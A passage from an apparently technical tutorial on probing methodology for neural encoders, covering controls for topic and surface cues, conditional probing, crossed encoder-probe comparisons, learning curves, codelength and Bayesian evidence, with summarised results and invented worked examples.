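Subtracting one vector from the other removes whatever they share because of their topic. The probe grades a new query by how far its vector extends along w. Real emergencies are rare in search logs, so a language model rewrote low-grade queries as high-grade ones, and a different model checked the grades.

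This was impossible for topic sensitivity, since changing the grade means changing the topic. For 82 percent of the high-grade queries on that scale, they subtracted the average of all low-grade queries, most of which were administrative. The results differ accordingly:

| Scale | High-grade queries with a matched partner | Share of variance along w explained by topic | Agreement with oncologists |
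|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 79% | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Psychological urgency | 54% | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0% | 0.81 | 0.49 |

(Agreement is a weighted kappa on about 90 real queries, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores are somewhat optimistic, because the same queries determined which encoder and instruction to report.)

Missing pairs can't fully explain the 0.81, because a scale that grades subject matter should vary with topic. A better test compares rewriting a query at a new grade with paraphrasing it at the same grade. Rewriting at a new grade moved the query 3.7 times as far along w as paraphrasing did for medical urgency and 6.2 times as far for psychological urgency, but only 1.9 times as far for topic sensitivity.

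Rewriting can also create its own cue, since a language model wrote the high-grade training queries and patients wrote their low-grade partners. That cue couldn't have helped on the real test queries, because patients wrote all of them. But the logs contained only two queries expressing suicidal intent, so the top of the psychological scale is barely tested on real text.

The study may also show the reversal in the invented example. Řeháček and colleagues compared four encoders, and without special instructions the two that scored highest on medical urgency (0.34 and 0.30) scored lowest on topic sensitivity (0.38 and 0.36). The other two scored 0.25 and 0.21 on urgency and 0.42 and 0.45 on topic sensitivity. The study used so few queries that these gaps may be due to chance.

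### What a classifier can do with surface features alone

If matched pairs aren't available, a researcher can at least measure how much surface cues help the probe. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) does this for benchmark contamination, where a language model has seen test questions during training. The probe is used to separate suspect items from items the model has not seen, and any difference in topic or style between the two sets will help it.

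The bar to clear is a linear classifier trained on four kinds of surface features:

- the average of the model's token vectors before any layer has processed them
- short character sequences
- simple counts, such as length and punctuation
- the likelihood of the text under a separate language model

Its accuracy varied greatly between datasets:

| Items to separate | Accuracy of surface classifier |
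|---|---|
| Wikipedia texts from before and after a cutoff date (WikiMIA) | 85.5–85.6 |
| Training and validation texts from the Pile, a large text collection | 49.0–52.1 |
| Random parts of one test file, only one of which a model had trained on | 50.8–51.5 |

A probe score of 85 on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence that the model memorized anything, whereas a score of 60 on either of the other two datasets would be well above the baseline.

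Braun found that subtracting the surface score S from the probe's score can lead to frequent false alarms. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the largest such difference across layers gave false alarms 3 percent of the time with 96 surface features, 53 percent with 400 and 99 percent with 1,200. A classifier with more features needs more examples to find the useful direction, so the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65.2 to 57.0, which lowered the score the probe had to beat. Adding surface features to be thorough can therefore make the test less strict.

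Subtracting S also does nothing for a comparison of two encoders, because it cancels:

(R_A − S) − (R_B − S) = R_A − R_B

In the hospital example, a classifier that sees only the topic scores 90. Encoder A also scores 90, so its lead over encoder B may come from topic rather than urgency. But B scores below 90 even though it represents urgency better, so failing to beat the topic-only classifier doesn't show that an encoder lacks the property.

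Layers of one model can differ in how well they expose surface cues, just as two encoders can. To measure this, Braun split unseen items into two groups that differed in a surface feature and probed every layer to tell the groups apart. Accuracy varied across layers by up to 29.1 points on WikiMIA but by at most 3.9 on the Pile. In one simulation, subtracting these accuracies layer by layer reduced the false alarm rate from 72 to 5 percent.

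However, the correction is itself an estimate. In four tests on models deliberately trained on test items, the correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times as variable as the result expected by chance. When Braun included that variability, one test's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. None of the tests established contamination.

### Giving both encoders the cue

The hospital comparison fails because A exposes the topic better than B. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, remove this kind of advantage by giving the probe the cue directly. Let b be a baseline vector that contains the cue, and let [b; h] be the baseline and the representation joined end to end. The conditional score is

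R([b; h]) − R([b; 0])

where the zeros keep the input the same length. The usual comparison with a baseline is R(h) − R(b). That comparison penalises an encoder for lacking what the baseline already has. A vector that recorded only the unusual parts of speech, such as "run" used as a noun, would score below a plain word vector, although it contains exactly what the word vector lacks. Conditional probing would give it full credit.

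For two encoders with the same baseline, the difference between conditional scores is R([b; h_A]) − R([b; h_B]). This doesn't reduce to R_A − R_B, because both probes also receive the cue as input.

If b gives the hospital's probe the topic, cross-entropy distinguishes the two encoders but accuracy doesn't. Accuracy is 90 percent with either encoder, since topic is still the most reliable signal. Knowing the topic leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about urgency. Adding A's vector removes 0.011 bits of this and adding B's removes 0.105, because B's urgency signal is much more informative about when the topic is misleading.

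Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear probes, using its word vectors, which ignore context, as the baseline. The table gives the gains in bits:

| Property | Usual: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
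| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on the 17 tags, and from 0.04 to 0.01 on the fine-grained tags. Much of its apparent advantage on both tag sets therefore came from information already in the word vectors. Layer 1 keeps most of its lead on dependency labels.

The remaining leads on parts of speech are too small to trust. In theory, a conditional gain can't be smaller than the usual one, because a probe can ignore b. But for layer 1 on sentiment it is 0.01 bits smaller, so errors of about that size evidently occur, at least on the smaller sentiment dataset.

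In RoBERTa, which has 12 layers above its word vectors, the usual comparison suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The conditional scores show that the information that fades is mostly already in the word vectors, and that the part not available from them persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

### Neighbouring words

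Conditional probing controls only for what b contains, and a word vector contains nothing about the words around it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, asked how much a representation reveals about those words. They gave an MLP probe the vector of one word and trained it to name the word one, two or three places away, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. The accuracies in percent are:

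| Word to name | BERT, best layer | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 62.3 | 43.7 | 12.1 |
| Previous | 51.2 | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| Two places away | 24.2 | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Three places away | 14.7 | 12.8 | 5.6 |

These figures probably understate how much information a grammar probe could use, since a wrong guess may still be a similar word, such as another form of the same verb.

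Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis", that a probe for grammar may use only the identities of neighbouring words and work out the grammar itself. They ask whether BERT does better than ELMo on syntax probes because it represents grammar better or because it preserves neighbouring words more exactly. This is the same problem as in the hospital example, with neighbouring words in place of topic, and their experiment doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

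They argue that the usual baselines can't rule out the hypothesis. Control tasks measure memorisation, and plain word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words. An untrained network mixes in that information, but perhaps in a less usable form.

Probes recovered nearby words best from Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, but tagged less accurately with them than with the trained language model. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. The trained model could still have stored the neighbouring words in a form more useful for tagging, for example by giving similar words similar vectors.

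Restricting the probe to few training examples didn't resolve the question either. With up to 1,024 examples, probes for dependency labels did better on BERT's initial word vectors than on its sixth layer. If the sixth layer stored grammatical relations ready to use, its advantage should have been largest when the probe had few examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that words are easier to recognise in the word vectors, which helps with simple cases such as "the".

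A more direct test would include the neighbours' word vectors in the baseline b and compare conditional scores for BERT and ELMo. A linear probe could only add up the neighbours' separate contributions, so if one model still scored higher, the difference might come from combinations of words.

### Predicting the vector from the properties

Conditional probing tests one target property at a time. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of prediction to compare several correlated properties at once. Their "Encoding Probe" is a penalised linear regression that predicts the representation from a set of known features, much like the reverse predictivity of Kutluozen and colleagues. They measure the share of the representation's variance that the features leave unexplained, then remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much that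 share rises.

In a hypothetical example, all the features together leave 40 percent of the variance unexplained. Removing the grammatical features raises this to 43 percent, removing the word features to 52, and removing both to 60. Grammar then accounts for 3 points that nothing else explains, and words for 12. Either group can explain the remaining 5 of the 20 points added by removing both.

Shen and colleagues tested BERT and three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes on the basic wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. But acoustic and phonetic features each explained more of the vectors' variance than speaker identity did.

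In the top layers of a version tuned to recognise speakers, almost all the explained variance depended on speaker identity, and removing the phonetic features made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers.

On BERT and on two versions of wav2vec2, removing either the grammatical or the word features left more variance unexplained. Shen and colleagues conclude that these models encode syntax beyond what words alone can explain. That may be right, but the features leave room for doubt:

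- The grammatical group includes the word's position and the length of the sentence, which could explain variance without any knowledge of grammar.
- A 100-number fastText vector stands in for the word. A linear probe recovered its part of speech only 62.8 percent of the time, far less than a lookup by word usually achieves, so some of the apparent contribution of grammar may be word identity that fastText missed.

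The size of a feature group also affects its measured contribution. When Shen and colleagues reduced the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the vectors' contribution in the basic wav2vec2 model fell to about 57 percent of its original value. They therefore trust comparisons of the same features across models more than rankings of different features within one model.

They list several problems their method doesn't solve. It finds associations but can't show what causes a representation or whether the network uses it, and a linear regression may miss nonlinear relations. The results also depend on which features the researcher chose, and omitted features can still influence the contributions of those included.

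### Holding a property constant while the encoder trains

A correlated property can also mislead a researcher about why an encoder has some information. If a network trained on an inference task yields a good tense probe, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the task requires tense. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this reasoning by training encoders on control datasets, in which the property never varies.

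They used the inference dataset MultiNLI (MNLI) and kept only the 69,652 training pairs of sentences in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help an encoder distinguish the answers on such data. For comparison, they trained the same architectures on equally many ordinary pairs, and they repeated the procedure for singular subjects and singular objects. An MLP probe then predicted each property on a separate dataset that included both values, where guessing scores 50:

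| Encoder | Tense: varied | Constant | Subject: varied | Constant | Object: varied | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last vector | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Holding a property constant lowered the score by only 0.8 points on average. Memorised words can't explain the high scores, because the probe's data were split by word.

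Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the averaged LSTM's tense score fell from 82.5 to 61.4. Even with random vectors, training on past-tense pairs gave about the same tense scores (61.4 to 63.1) as training on ordinary pairs (61.1 to 63.9).

Tense was not perfectly constant. An automatic parser selected the sentences, and its method matched the probing dataset's tense labels only 89.4 percent of the time. Verbs outside the main clause could also vary in tense. Tense may therefore have been slightly useful to some encoders.

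An artificial task avoids this difficulty. Ravichander and colleagues trained LSTMs to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Narrower LSTMs, with as few as 10 hidden units instead of 600, did equally well at the main task but retained less information about the c. A wider encoder can therefore score higher in a probing comparison because it retains information that its task doesn't require.

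## Encoder rankings that change with the probe or the amount of training data

A controlled comparison of two encoders measures the lead of one over the other with one probe and one amount of training data. The lead may shrink or reverse with a different probe or more examples. Zhang and Bowman's autoencoder scored below an untrained LSTM when the probes were trained on all the training sentences, but above it when they were trained on 1 percent. A researcher who changes only the encoder can't discover this because she tests only one probe and one training size.

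### Crossing encoders with probes

In a crossed design, the researcher trains every kind of probe on every encoder at several training sizes. Two encoders, three kinds of probe and four sizes make 24 combinations, before any tuning or repeats. She uses the same test set throughout. At each size she gives both encoders the same training examples, so that an easy subset can't favour one of them.

Here are invented scores for two encoders and two probes at one training size:

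| | Linear probe | MLP probe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 85 | 88 | 86.5 |
| Encoder B | 81 | 92 | 86.5 |
| Lead of A | +4 | −4 | 0 |

The interaction is the difference between the encoders under one probe minus the difference under the other:

[R(T, E_A, f₁) − R(T, E_B, f₁)] − [R(T, E_A, f₂) − R(T, E_B, f₂)]

The interaction in the table is (85 − 81) − (88 − 92) = 8 points. The ranking reverses because the interaction is larger than A's 4-point lead under the linear probe. If the interaction were 3 points, A would still lead by 1 point under the MLP. The encoders look equally good when their scores are averaged over the two probes, at 86.5 each, even though they differ by 4 points under each probe.

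The same formula covers training size if f₁ and f₂ are the same kind of probe trained on, say, 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

When a change of probe or training set size only shrinks one encoder's lead over another, the result can depend on the scale used to measure performance, as can a comparison of gains across tasks. A reversal in the ranking remains when accuracy is converted into error rates or log-odds, because the conversion doesn't change which encoder is better under each probe.

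### Seven sentence encoders, four classifiers, six training sizes

Belinkov notes that in a few studies, including one by Conneau and colleagues, more complex probes gave higher scores but similar rankings of the representations. He calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal and adds that a ranking may still reverse if researchers measure selectivity instead of accuracy.

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, crossed seven sentence encoders with four classifiers, six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples, and nine English tasks. The classifiers were logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and naive Bayes, which treats the numbers in a vector as independent once the label is known. For each pair of settings, where a setting is a classifier and a training size, they correlated the seven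 encoders' scores and averaged the correlations over the tasks. A correlation near 1 means the encoders compare in nearly the same way under both settings.

| Classifiers compared | Average correlation | Lowest, over pairs of training sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| MLP and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
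| MLP and naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Changing only the training size also mattered. With logistic regression, the average correlation between two sizes was 0.81 and the lowest was 0.50.

The true agreement is probably somewhat higher than Eger and colleagues reported, because they counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With seven encoders, that removes any correlation weaker than about 0.55. Naive Bayes was also the only classifier they didn't tune, and its independence assumption suits neural representations badly, so its disagreement with the others may be due more to the classifier than to the encoders. Rankings were fairly stable but far from identical between logistic regression and an MLP, the two probes researchers use most.

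Eger and colleagues looked for the setting whose encoder ranking agreed best with the rankings from other settings, and chose logistic regression with 10,000 training examples. Rankings agreed least with the others at 2,000 examples and at 100,000, the default in SentEval, a widely used toolkit for testing sentence encoders. But these were the smallest and largest sizes tested, and a middle size would look more stable simply because it is closer to the other sizes. Eger and colleagues also warn against mistaking their region of stability for a "region of truth". When they used about the same setting for Turkish, Russian and Georgian, the encoders' scores on a task often showed no detectable correlation with their English scores.

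### Speech encoders under a second set of probes

SUPERB, a popular benchmark for speech encoders, prescribes one probe for each task. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, tested nine encoders with probes modelled on SUPERB's and then with replacements from the literature on each task. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means that the ranking stayed the same:

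| Task | SUPERB-style probe | Replacement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | LSTM | Conformer | 0.97 |
| Verifying a speaker | X-vector network | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.75 |
| Recognising a user's intent | Average over time, then linear | LSTM, then linear | 0.66 |
| Transcribing Welsh | LSTM | Small network on each time step | 0.62 |
| Transcribing English conversation | LSTM | ContextNet | 0.56 |
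| Recognising emotion | Average over time, then linear | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.22 |
| Transcribing Basque | LSTM | Small network on each time step | 0.15 |

(For emotion, Zaiem and colleagues list a rank correlation of 0.34 and a linear one of 0.22. Their individual scores give these two values the other way round.)

The emotion task contains the clearest reversal. Four of the encoders come in a Base version with about 95 million parameters and a Large one with about 315 million. Their accuracies were:

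| Encoder | Linear: Base | Linear: Large | ECAPA-TDNN: Base | ECAPA-TDNN: Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 67.5 | 71.3 | 78.2 | 71.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 68.4 |
| Data2vec | 63.0 | 64.1 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| WavLM | 67.1 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 77.4 |

With the linear probe, every Large version beats its Base version. With ECAPA-TDNN, a convolutional network with attention, as the probe, only WavLM Large beats its Base version. HuBERT Large leads HuBERT Base by 3.8 points with the linear probe but trails it by 6.7 with ECAPA-TDNN, an interaction of (71.3 − 67.5) − (71.5 − 78.2) = 10.5 points.

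The other two reversals are less convincing. Data2vec's Base version leads by only 0.7 points, on recordings from ten speakers. The Large wav2vec 2.0 scored lower with ECAPA-TDNN than with the linear probe, which suggests the bigger probe trained badly on that encoder. Better settings might undo the reversal.

The Basque result is also hard to interpret, because the low correlation is between a ranking from a usable probe and one from a probe that failed on every encoder. Replacing the LSTM, which had 40 million parameters, with a probe of about 2 million raised the average word error rate from 45 to 69 percent. The Large wav2vec 2.0 fell from best of the nine encoders to worst, but every encoder had an error rate of at least 56 percent with the smaller probe.

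Changing the probe can change the size of the gap between encoders even when their ranking stays the same. On the intent task, the Large versions led their Base versions by an average of 14.2 points with the linear probe and 3.3 with the LSTM. A change in the scale of the scores doesn't explain the narrower gap, because HuBERT's Large version made 35 percent fewer errors than its Base version with the linear probe but only 3 percent fewer with the LSTM. Zaiem and colleagues argue that benchmarks with small probes may therefore encourage developers to build needlessly large encoders. They cite a related 2022 finding in vision by Dubois and colleagues, who reported that replacing a linear probe with an MLP changes which pretraining settings work best and allows smaller representations.

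Only the LibriSpeech ranking stayed almost the same when the probe changed, even when Zaiem and colleagues tried a third probe. They suspect that the encoders overfit to LibriSpeech because it is part of their pretraining data. The size of the gaps between encoders may also contribute. With the LSTM probe, the Large versions made roughly 40 percent fewer errors than the Base versions, so a change of probe could have reversed their order only by affecting the two very differently.

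### When the probe also chooses the layers

Changing the probe in these experiments also changed the weighting of the encoder's layers. Each probe took a weighted sum of all the layers as input and learned the weights during training. The linear emotion probes relied on one or a few late layers, whereas ECAPA-TDNN spread its weights more widely or favoured early layers.

Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, a longer version of the study, separated the two changes for Data2vec and WavLM. They trained each probe with its own layer weights and again with the weights that the other probe had learned:

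| Probe and layer weights | Data2vec Base | Data2vec Large | WavLM Base | WavLM Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, own weights | 63.0 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 75.3 |
| Linear, ECAPA-TDNN's weights | 63.0 | 63.9 | 67.9 | 75.3 |
| ECAPA-TDNN, linear probe's weights | 62.6 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 72.2 |
| ECAPA-TDNN, own weights | 72.1 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 |

ECAPA-TDNN averaged about 73 with its own layer weights and 68.6 with the linear probe's weights, which was about one point above the linear probe. The linear probe gained nothing from ECAPA-TDNN's weights, so most of ECAPA-TDNN's advantage required both the bigger network and its own layer weights. The Data2vec reversal disappeared when ECAPA-TDNN used the linear probe's weights, with the Large version leading by 5.3 points.

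Results may also depend less on the encoder when the probe is powerful. With the x-vector network as the probe, all nine pretrained encoders verified speakers better than simple sound spectra did. With ECAPA-TDNN, the spectra had an error rate of 3.41 percent and beat two of the encoders. By running this baseline with every probe, researchers can check whether a high score still depends on the encoder.

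### Learning curves that cross

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, studied the other factor in the crossed design, the number of training examples. They plotted a probe's loss on new examples against the size of its training set. If the curves for two encoders cross, which encoder is better depends on how many training examples the researcher uses.

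They construct a case in which this must happen. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label records whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The other is the string itself. With 20 training examples, a probe on the noisy copy scores 90 percent and a probe on the string does little better than guess. With 200 examples, a probe that solves the resulting equations can almost certainly identify the secret positions and score 100 percent on the string, while the noisy copy still allows only 90. (The numbers are illustrative, since Whitney and colleagues give the argument for any length and error rate.)

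The crossing also depends on the probe. If there were two or more secret positions, a logistic regression wouldn't find the pattern in the string however much data it had, for the same reason that it couldn't predict agreement from the number of the subject and the verb.

Whitney and colleagues then found crossings on real data. One experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and another used part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. Lower losses in the table are better.

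| Task and representation | Loss, few examples | Loss, many examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: network pretrained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Digits: raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Digits: autoencoder pretrained on digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |
| Tags: ELMo word vectors | 0.75 | 0.17 | More than 474,838 |
| Tags: ELMo layer 1 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 237,967 |
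| Tags: ELMo layer 2 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 474,838 |

("Few" is 60 examples for digits and 461 for tags. "Many" is 31,936 and 474,838.)

As the amount of training data grows, the autoencoder goes from best to worst on digits. With the least data, ELMo's word vectors do about as well as layer 1 and much better than layer 2, but with the most data their loss is about twice that of either layer.

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε instead of a training size. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the probe's expected loss reaches ε, as in the last column. Their surplus description length adds up how far the loss lies above ε at each training size:

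Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. If the loss never rises with more data, both measures stop changing once the probe has reached the target. Before that, the researcher can report only a lower bound. This is useful with 60 digits, when none of the representations comes near a loss of 0.1 and any ranking would be premature.

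The choice of ε can reverse a ranking, just as the choice of training size can. With ε set to 0.8 on digits, the autoencoder needs at most 60 examples and the network pretrained on photographs needs more. With ε set to 0.1, the pretrained network needs 3,395 examples and the autoencoder needs more than 31,936. Both measures also depend on the probe and its training settings, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage of ε is that a user can often justify the choice, for example if a product needs 95 percent accuracy and labels are expensive.

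### Codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine the results at several training sizes into one number. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the online code, she sends them in blocks. Nobody has trained a probe before the first block, so each label in it costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They repeat this until Bob has every label. The codelength is

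t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | their representations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i, and the sum runs over i from 1 to the number of blocks minus one. A label to which the probe gives a probability of ½ costs one bit, and a label to which it gives 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. An encoder gets a short codelength if probes on it learn quickly and end up accurate.

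The table gives an invented example with two labels:

| Labels sent | Bits per label, encoder A | Bits per label, encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With 800 labels, A's codelength is 100 + 50 + 80 + 140 = 370 bits and B's is 100 + 90 + 120 + 80 = 390 bits, so A is better. With 1,600 labels, B is better because A's total grows to 610 bits and B's only to 470.

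The division into blocks can also reverse the ranking. If Alice sends the first 200 of the 800 labels as one block, A needs 200 + 80 + 140 = 420 bits and B needs 200 + 120 + 80 = 400. The longer first block covers the range in which A learned faster, so that advantage isn't counted. Voita and Titov's first block holds only 0.1 percent of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the total number of labels sent.

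Dataset size also changed the ranking in Whitney and colleagues' experiments. With 461 tagging examples, ELMo's word vectors had the shortest codelength of the three layers, 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 474,838 examples, they had the longest, 92,403 nats against 52,649.

### Ten probe settings

Voita and Titov tested how codelength responds to the probe by training MLPs with one or two hidden layers and 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units in each. For each of these ten settings, they compared part-of-speech tagging with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns every word type a random tag. The table gives the range over the ten settings, with online codelengths in thousands of bits:

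| ELMo layer | Accuracy: tagging | Control | Codelength: tagging | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.5–93.7 | 92.7–97.2 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| Layer 2 | 97.0–97.3 | 75.0–89.4 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of the ten settings, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong in those eight settings and codelength always correct.

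Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that a word always has the same random tag, but its real tag can change with context. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every context, so a large probe with enough data should be more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Accuracy is misleading only if the researcher takes it to measure how regular the relation between vectors and tags is. Codelength is a better measure of that regularity, because a probe needs far more examples to learn thousands of arbitrary tags, which increases the codelength.

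This test also compares two tasks on one encoder. The same results are less dramatic when used to rank encoders. Tagging accuracy and codelength both ranked layer 1 first, layer 2 second and layer 0 last in all ten settings, but codelength separated layers 1 and 2 more clearly. Layer 1 led layer 2 in accuracy by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and a change of random seed could reverse the order, from 97.48 for layer 1 and 97.31 for layer 2 to 97.38 and 97.48. Layer 1's codelength was about 20 percent shorter than layer 2's, and the codelength ranking held for all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried.

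The control codelengths varied much more, with layer 1's rising from 477 to 790 as the probes got narrower. Subtracting one codelength from the other, as is done for selectivity, therefore gives a number that depends heavily on the probe's width.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly. It adds the cost of describing the weights, relative to a prior distribution that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, to the cost of the labels under those weights. Weights that need little precision are cheap. The two codes usually agreed, but some close rankings differed:

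| Task | Variational: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Online: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 27 | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| Relations between words | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

On a task about identifying which phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter for an untrained second layer (54.3) than for the trained one (56.8), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65). A small difference in codelength is therefore more reliable if both codes show it.

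### Bayesian evidence

Codelength still requires the researcher to choose a probe. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, instead select a suitable one for each representation. They begin with a probe specification P, such as an MLP with one hidden layer and a certain weight penalty. P defines a prior, which gives every possible probe f of that kind a probability before anyone sees the labels. The evidence is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over this prior:

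p(labels | h, P) = ∫ p(labels | f) p(f | h, P) df

Averaging lowers the evidence for needlessly flexible probe families. With ten examples and two possible labels each, a fixed probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.8 has an evidence of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Another family might contain one perfect probe for each of the 1,024 possible labellings, all equally likely under the prior. One of these probes fits the data perfectly, but the family's evidence is only 1/1,024, or about 0.001, because the family would have fitted any other labels just as well.

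Immer and colleagues score a representation by the highest evidence that any probe specification reaches on it. Their specifications were linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, each with a range of penalties. Two encoders can therefore be scored with different probes. The comparison is fair in the same sense as one with separately tuned penalties, because both encoders have the same options.

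The selected probe was an MLP on most word-level tasks, but it was linear for every representation on two of the four sentence-level tasks. BERT had higher evidence than fastText for dependency labels in all the languages tested, but fastText did better on verb tense and on every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues think fastText's use of word fragments suits Turkish, which builds words from many endings. The Turkish result fits Pimentel and colleagues' finding that fastText outperformed BERT on Turkish parts of speech, even with the best of 50 MLPs. fastText's lead is therefore less likely to be due to a poorly chosen probe for BERT, at least among probes of these sizes.

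Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat pretrained ones. They used a new random vector for every token, which carries no information about the text. An untrained LSTM's vectors carry a lot of information about it, so this result doesn't show whether the model evidence would distinguish trained encoders from untrained ones.

The evidence is itself closely related to a codelength. By the rules of probability, the log evidence equals

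Σ log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, h)

so it scores each label by a prediction based on all the labels before it, as an online code with blocks of one example would. The evidence therefore depends on the size of the dataset too, and an encoder that allows fast early learning can lose its lead as more labels arrive. It also depends on the priors and on which kinds of probe the researcher includes. For MLPs nobody can compute the integral exactly. Immer and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution over plausible weights with a bell curve around the best ones, and this can be inaccurate when several very different sets of weights fit the data.

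### What to report when rankings cross

If the encoders swap places, the researcher should publish the whole grid of scores or the learning curves, and state where the crossing lies. A claim might then read "A leads with a linear probe up to about 10,000 examples, and B leads beyond that". A single summary can accompany the grid, along with the choices behind it:

| Summary | Choices to report with it |
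|---|---|
| Online codelength | Dataset size, block boundaries, order of examples, probe and its training settings |
| Variational codelength | Dataset size, prior over the weights, starting size of the probe |
| ε sample complexity or surplus description length | Target loss, probe and its training settings, whether the probe reached the target |
| Bayesian evidence | Dataset size, kinds of probe included, priors, method of approximation |

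Before interpreting a change in the encoder ranking, researchers should check that every probe trained properly. If an MLP scores below a linear probe on one encoder, as ECAPA-TDNN did on wav2vec 2.0 Large, it may need more data or different settings. Pareto curves can then show whether the ranking changes as soon as the probe has a few hidden units or only when it is large.

The purpose of the comparison often determines which part of the grid matters. An engineer who has 500 labels and will run a linear probe should choose the encoder that scores higher in that cell, even if the other encoder scores higher in every other cell. A claim about usable information needs a training set large enough for the learning curves to have levelled off. The researcher should choose which cell to base her conclusion on before she sees any scores, because a grid of 24 cells gives her many chances to find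 one that favours her preferred encoder. If her question doesn't specify a probe or a training size, she has no basis for calling either encoder better overall.

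## Statistical tests, sample size and repeated runs

Every score in a grid of encoders and probes depends partly on which test examples were sampled and on the particular training runs. Even two equally good encoders will rarely score the same, so the researcher needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Two probes, one test set

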